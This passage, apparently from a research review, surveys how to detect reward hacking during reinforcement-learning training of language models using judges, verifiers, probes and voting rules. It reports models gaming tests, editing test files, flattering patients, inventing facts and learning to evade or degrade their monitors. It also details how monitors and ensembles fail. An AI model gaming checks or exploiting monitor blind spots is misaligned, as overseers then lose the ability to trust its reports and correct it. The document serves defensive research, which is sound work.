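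The panel's rejections showed that one training judge was weak. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of rubric items newly marked as satisfied by the training judge since the last check that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the panel did not expose a weakness in the rubric when its members used the rubric themselves. Although the three judges came from different companies, they shared an error because they followed the same criteria. They preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less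 concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking whether statements were true or penalising unwanted content.

The judges without the rubric are not a fully reliable reference either, since they may prefer short answers for reasons that a doctor would reject. Still, the reversal shows that changing the question put to the evaluators can reveal an error that changing the evaluators does not.

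### What a complete training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the history of training has the same limit as the scores at any one moment. They study training with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer, and assume that it accepts every correct answer but may also accept some wrong ones. For example, a verifier that runs a program on a few test cases may accept code that fails on other inputs.

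Their training record is generous. It contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. Now compare two possible worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong. Start training from the same policy in both, with the same random choices:

1. The policies are identical, so they write the same answer to the first prompt.
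2. The verifier gives the same verdict, because its verdict depends only on the prompt and the answer.
3. The training algorithm sees the same information and makes the same update, so the policies are still identical at the next step.

The two records therefore stay identical throughout training. A monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that gaming occurs is not enough to find it. Moya and colleagues prove that, for any accepted answer, some possible answer key would make such a monitor wrong about that answer at least half the time.

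Like Afrin and Shihab's proof, this one changes the true quality while leaving all the evaluators' outputs unchanged. The argument also extends from one verifier to an ensemble. If each member's vote depends only on the prompt and the answer, the two worlds remain indistinguishable even when all the votes are recorded.

The result rules out only a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers are. A monitor can still succeed if it has information about the task that excludes one of the two worlds. For example, the requirement that a program work on all inputs lets a monitor recognise code that merely lists the expected outputs of the tests. Like an anchor, this information is outside evidence.

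In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a signal from inside the policy helped detect a weak judge but did not reveal problems with the rubric. They had each policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same policy found those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In four training runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. But the panel was also applying the rubric. With the stronger training judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

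Moya and colleagues then tested the benefit of adding audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. A small language model had to replace all the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

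The correction pushes the policy away from wrong answers found by audits, but only in directions that don't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or gamed, any probability that gamed answers lose goes to correct ones. The share of correct test answers was 97.2% when all accepted answers were audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The task was simple, with one obvious way to cheat, and the audits were error-free, so the results do not show how many audits a realistic task would need.

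### When disagreement remains a useful flag

Disagreement can prove that judges have made mistakes. If two judges give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 30 of 100 answers, exactly one of them is wrong each time. They have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one judge is right no more than 85% of the time. If they agree on all 100, both could be right every time or wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a general method on this asymmetry. The method works out which combinations of accuracies are possible given the judges' answers, and raises an alarm if none meets a required standard.

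A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), emphasises that such alarms have no false positives, but they can miss a lot. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each judged 25 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. Their totals alone were enough to prove that at least one grader was less than about 46% accurate on at least one of the three verdicts. GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was much lower, at about 14%.

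Agreement is also informative when evaluators tend to make different errors and nobody has selected the items to fool them. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different families solve problems separately and measured how often they all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of 500 competition mathematics problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from a broad multiple-choice test. A developer could therefore rely on unanimous answers much more for the mathematics problems than for the multiple-choice test. Common misconceptions or errors in the answer key are more likely explanations for the 14% than the test's ten-option format, to which Liu attributes it. Three models guessing among nine wrong options would all match only about once in 81 times.

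Flagging answers on which judges disagree can be useful even if nobody checks them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with two language-model judges. When the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the program gave that answer the average reward for its group, so it had no direct effect on training. Doing this for about 5% of the answers raised the policy's score on a medical test from 0.307 to 0.347. The best of five judges used alone produced a policy that scored 0.339.

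The evidence for this filter is mixed. On a sample of 1,000 test prompts, the 30% threshold scored higher than no filter, but three other thresholds scored lower than no filter. Dropping only 2% of the answers reduced the score from 0.314 to 0.273, which is surprisingly large and may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The 30% threshold was also the best of those tried on prompts from the same medical test. For science questions, a separate set of prompts determined the threshold. There, a version of the method that also gave more weight to confident judges scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

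A disagreement filter also doesn't correct for preferences the judges share. In the same study, about 4% of the original model's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, the share was between 16% and 97%, depending on which of the four measured judges was used. If both judges in a pair reward length, they will agree about a padded answer and the filter will keep it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that the filter may also discard an answer because one judge has correctly detected a danger that the other missed.

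Developers who can have people check only some answers have reason to divide the checks. They can check answers with high disagreement to find private errors and see which member was wrong. To find shared errors, they need to check a random sample of the answers that every member scored highly. They have to keep checking such samples during training, because the policy may learn to exploit a shared error that was rare when training began.

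## Monitors and probes that flag gaming during training

A developer who uses several monitors must decide how many of them have to flag an answer before a person checks it or a program lowers its reward.

### One flag, two or three

Suppose three monitors each catch 60% of gamed outputs and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. By the same calculation as for Condorcet's juries, a majority rule catches 65% of gamed outputs and wrongly flags 0.7% of honest ones. An any-flag rule, which acts on a single flag, misses a gamed output only when all three monitors miss it. That happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so the rule catches 94% of gamed outputs, but it also flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of honest ones.

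How much a reviewer can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are gamed. At a base rate of 1%, the majority rule flags 65 gamed outputs and 72 honest ones out of 10,000, so 47% of its flags are right. The any-flag rule flags 94 gamed outputs and 1,412 honest ones, so 6% of its flags are right.

Correlation between monitors affects the rules differently. The table compares independent monitors with monitors that all copy a single draw on a random 40% of outputs, as in the earlier model of copying voters.

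| Rule | Monitors | Gamed outputs caught | Honest outputs flagged | Flags that are right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | – | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Any flag | independent | 94% | 14% | 6% |
| Any flag | copying | 80% | 11% | 7% |
| Majority | independent | 65% | 0.7% | 47% |
| Majority | copying | 63% | 2.4% | 21% |
| All three | independent | 22% | 0.01% | 95% |
| All three | copying | 37% | 2.0% | 16% |

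Under the any-flag rule, the main harm from correlation is missed gaming, because the monitors miss the same outputs. Under the majority rule, the main harm is false flags, which more than triple. Correlation also changes a unanimous flag from nearly conclusive to probably wrong. Before choosing a rule, a developer should therefore measure separately how often the monitors miss the same gamed outputs and how often they flag the same honest ones.

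An any-flag rule makes sense when a person will sort out the false flags. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used one to study coding agents on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could read and edit the files that tested its solution. In the study's most thorough procedure, a person reviewed a solution if any of five language-model judges flagged it, if it failed tests hidden from the agent, or if the agent had edited the test files.

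On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each gamed 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44%, 22% and 33% respectively. If a warning were raised whenever any of the three hypothetical monitors flagged gaming, 77% of warnings would be right at a base rate of one third, compared with 6% at a base rate of 1%. The measured rate also depends on how gaming is defined. Claude Code wrote partial solutions that relied on shortcuts for another 21% of the clear problems, which Gabor and colleagues counted as misbehaviour but not as gaming.

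On the clear problems, the judges GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when measured against the human reviews, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution. But the reviewers looked mainly at flagged solutions and only spot-checked the rest. A gamed solution that every detector missed would usually have counted as honest, so the measured rates of gaming are lower bounds.

The base rate also changes during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for particular words, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight setups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In five of the six, the feature then became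 at least 40% more common within 100 steps. A flagging rule that suits the start of training may therefore work poorly soon afterwards.

### When the policy trains against its monitor

In the arithmetic so far, the monitors' error rates stay fixed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens when a monitor's flags affect the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks where gaming arises without any prompting:

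- In coding, the policy earned points for passing tests, but a flaw let it interfere with the tests.
- In medical chat, an answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer. A wrong answer earned half a point if it agreed with the patient's own mistaken suggestion.
- In writing biographies, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, so the policy could gain by inventing them.

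Each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds. A coding run counted as gaming if gamed answers eventually outnumbered correct ones or if the policy stopped producing useful answers. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in gaming.

One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described the grading process but not the flaw. An answer flagged by the monitor lost as many points as a correct solution earned. On a set of gamed and honest programs collected beforehand, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. Most runs still gamed with either monitor's penalty in place.

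To find out how much accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing gaming and at preserving the policy's ability to solve problems.

The rewards help explain this. A correct solution earns 3 points, plus 0.5 because the code runs, and a successfully gamed one earns the same 3.5. A monitor that is right 90% of the time deducts 3 points from 90% of gamed answers, so gamed answers average 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. When gaming takes off, the policy can solve about 35% of the problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts, so an honest attempt averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, more than a gamed one.

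With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.4 for gaming and 0.65 for honesty, so gaming would still score higher. The real monitors gave little protection, since such a monitor could match them.

Unlike randomly flipped labels, a real monitor's errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. The judge missed a third of the gamed programs in the advance test. If those programs have something in common, a policy that learns to write only that kind can earn the full 3.5 points every time. In the experiments, the policy did learn to lower its monitor's accuracy, and a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work.

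### How training creates shared errors

Judges left out of the reward can also become less accurate during training. Wong and colleagues measured this in three of the runs that used Qwen3 235B as the penalty judge. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in training fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1).

These figures are imprecise because they come from only three runs, and the range for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%. All four judges used the same prompt, which may account for some of the shared loss, much as a common rubric misled Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges. Stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the shared loss.

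Even so, the result weakens the case for voting, because optimising against one member of an ensemble can create errors that the others share. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of gamed answers and err independently, so that a majority vote catches 90%. Training against one judge then shifts the policy until all three miss half of its gamed answers. Each judge now catches 40% and the majority 45%. The correlation between their errors on gamed answers rises from 0 to 0.67, although none of the judges has changed. Flagging every answer that at least one judge flags would still catch at most half of the gamed answers, even with a hundred such judges.

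Correlations measured before training are therefore a poor guide to how well an ensemble will perform later, and training could reduce a panel like Kohli's to fewer than two effective votes.

The damage was more local for probes. The penalised probe read layer 22 of the network's 36 layers, and Wong and colleagues had trained probes on the same data for layers 9, 18, 27 and 35. During training, the penalised probe's scores fell and the layer 18 probe's scores fell somewhat, but scores at the other three layers did not fall. Probes on distant layers could therefore be useful extra voters, but Wong and colleagues did not test such a vote. The policy also began by exploiting mistakes that the penalised probe had made from the start, and probes trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes.

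A monitor can lose accuracy without any visible sign. In one run with a very sensitive probe, gaming never took hold, so training looked like a success. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of gamed programs, down from 89%. If the policy had started gaming later, the probe would have missed about half of it. Retesting monitors on saved examples is an easy way to detect this loss of accuracy.

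### Changes that helped

Wong and colleagues found several ways to make a single monitor more effective in the coding task. Training on easier problems, where an honest attempt is more likely to earn the reward, reduced gaming even without a monitor. The share of unmonitored runs with gaming fell from 100% to 60% when the model initially solved the problems 49% of the time instead of 20%. Doubling the length of training barely changed the result.

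More capable judges also held up better. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy before training (85% and 86%), but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

Small or rare penalties did not stop the gaming, while large ones gave the policy more reason to learn to avoid flags. In the harshest setup, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote useless answers that the probe rarely flagged.

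Screening leaves flagged answers out of the policy update instead of penalising them, which puts less pressure on the policy. When probes flagged the answers, screening stopped the policy from learning to lower the probes' scores, although the policy could still exploit mistakes the probes already made. Screening did not help when judges flagged the answers.

Screening also depends on what the monitor counts as gaming. Using perfect labels, Wong and colleagues removed every answer that had successfully gamed the tests, but the model still learned to game them in four of ten runs. The labels did not cover failed attempts or correct answers that also tampered with the tests. Those answers stayed in training, and the model learned to tamper from them.

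In the other two tasks, they then used easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging, along with screening when they used the probe or a stronger model when they used the judge. In medical chat, gaming fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The rate of correct answers fell by about one point with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

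The improved medical probe caught 75% of gamed answers in an advance test but also flagged 48% of honest ones, which makes it nearly useless to a human reviewer. In training, a false flag removes only one answer's contribution to an update, so a developer can tolerate many more of them. This suggests screening out a training answer if any monitor flags it, and sending an answer to human review only if a majority do. However, all of these experiments used one monitor at a time.

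In the biography task, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points, almost eliminating it. With the judge, Wikipedia supported 32% of claims, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a policy trained without the loophole. The improved probe reduced gaming by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of gamed biographies in an advance test, but only about 30% of those that appeared as gaming became common in training.

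### The same detector on different data

Such drops also occur when nobody has trained a policy against the detector. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) collected eleven public datasets of gamed and honest behaviour and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gamed item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

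Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.960. Both classified about 93% of items correctly. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of honest items. Gemini had the lowest false-flag rate, 2.2%. If 1% of outputs were gamed, only 31% of the flags from a judge with that rate would be correct, even if it caught every gamed output.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the two datasets in which an agent used tools over many turns, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the others, and the share of gaming they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues note that the datasets also differ in their tasks, types of gaming and labelling, so the length and format of the records may not be the cause. However, the records in these two datasets most resemble the work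 of a deployed agent.

The judges also had different weak spots. Four judges were right on at least 98% of items about tampering with the reward but only 54% to 72% of items about manipulating the surrounding software. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest judge overall, scored 58% on the first kind and 79% on the second. These differences suggest that voting could help, but *RH-Detect* does not test it. The evidence is also limited, because there were at most 43 items of the second kind and GPT-5 Nano's lead over the next best judges came to about three of them.

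In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found equally sharp differences within a single programming task. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three turns. The model could edit the tests in one version of the task but only read them in the other. The next table shows how often each detector scored a gamed attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem.

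| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the code's structure | 81.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a judge | 78.5% | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| 22 features of the final files | 98.5% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Classifier on the policy's activations | 98.7% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Combined score | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The structural features were almost perfect when the policy could edit the tests and no better than guessing when it could not. The judge, by contrast, did worse when the policy could edit the tests. A developer who compared the two on only one version would have picked the wrong one for the other version.

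The choice of labels mattered even more. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise every attempt at gaming and others to recognise only successful ones. On problems with editable tests, the detectors trained on successes ranked an attempt above an honest answer only 13% to 65% of the time, and nearly all did worse than guessing. Their training data had labelled failed attempts as honest. This mislabelling affected detectors based on text, code features and activations alike, so a vote among them would have repeated the error, just as wrong labels caused errors in word-sense systems of different designs.

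How often the policy gamed depended heavily on the prompt. It gamed about a fifth of the time when told to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and about 1% of the time on read-only problems when the prompt did not invite shortcuts. The combined score can catch 99% of gamed attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If those rates held under both prompts, about 96% of its flags would be correct under the first prompt and 50% under the second.

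### Combining probes, judges and rules

*HACKTRACE* contains one of the few direct tests of an ensemble of gaming detectors. The ensemble has four members. Three are classifiers that read the policy's activations. One averages the activations over the answer or takes those at the last word, one looks for the eight most suspicious words or word fragments, and one looks for the most suspicious short stretch. The fourth member uses the 22 features of the final files. Jiang and colleagues put the four scores on a common scale and added them with equal weights.

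The ensemble ranked the wrong attempt higher in 0.3% of comparisons, compared with 1.3% for the activation classifier in the table and 1.5% for the file features. File features did better than activations when the policy could edit the tests, and worse when it could not. Local and topical clues complemented each other in much the same way in Towell and Voorhees's experiment on "line".

The ensemble also beat probes that read the model's activations after it was asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" These probes caught 91% to 93% of gamed attempts at the same 1% rate of false flags. They took about 30 milliseconds per attempt, compared with eight for the ensemble.

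The size of the one-percentage-point gain is uncertain. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels, and a human audit of 305 attempts differed from the labels in 3% of cases. Because that disagreement is larger than the gain, part of the gain may come from reproducing patterns in GPT-5.4's labelling.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested a rule check together with a language-model judge. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see a score equal to the share of orders marked complete. A high score could come from gaming or from honest mistakes. The 60 recorded episodes included 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures.

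| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Rules and judge combined | 14 | 1 |

The judge added nothing here because the two rules had been written for exactly these kinds of gaming. The more useful test used a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly, but both it and the rules missed all 25 new examples, so combining them could not have helped.

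A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples of the unfamiliar trick and none of 25 similar-looking honest failures, but its explanations were wrong every time. Adding it under an any-flag rule would have caught the trick. It would also have raised many more false alarms, because it flagged 10 of the 35 honest failures in the original episodes when given the same kind of record. All the examples of the trick came from one script, and Kezendirane did not test the judges on others.

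As of late 2026, there seems to be no published test in which a probe and a language-model judge vote on whether an output is gamed. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares an activation-based monitor with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished text, but a comparison does not show whether the two fail on the same outputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes that need little compute with detectors that need more, but it uses them to find high-stakes conversations, not gamed outputs.

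There is also little evidence on how different detectors hold up together in training, but *HACKTRACE* reports an encouraging case. Jiang and colleagues penalised the policy using a word-frequency detector, which at first ranked gamed solutions above honest ones 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, and 46% of the solutions that passed the tests were gamed. A classifier that read activations and was not used in training still flagged 96% of the gamed solutions that the word-frequency detector now scored as honest.

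This classifier barely shared the penalised detector's new errors, unlike the unused judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment. One plausible reason is that it used different evidence, whereas the four judges all read the same text with the same prompt. The word-frequency detector may also have been unusually easy to defeat. A penalty based on the 22 file features remained effective for the same 240 steps, with only 1.2% of passing solutions gamed.

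Penalties based on activation classifiers also worked if they were large enough. Passing the tests earned 1 point. With a penalty of at most half a point, a detected shortcut still earned more than an honest failure, and 81% of passing solutions were gamed, about the same as with no penalty. Penalties of up to 2 or 10 points reduced that share to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

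These classifiers were trained on thousands of gamed attempts by the same model on the same kind of task, while Wong and colleagues' first probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on gamed programs from their own coding task, it also suppressed gaming. But its scores fell during training runs with new random seeds, so even a probe trained on closely matched examples needs another detector, or a person, to check whether it still works.
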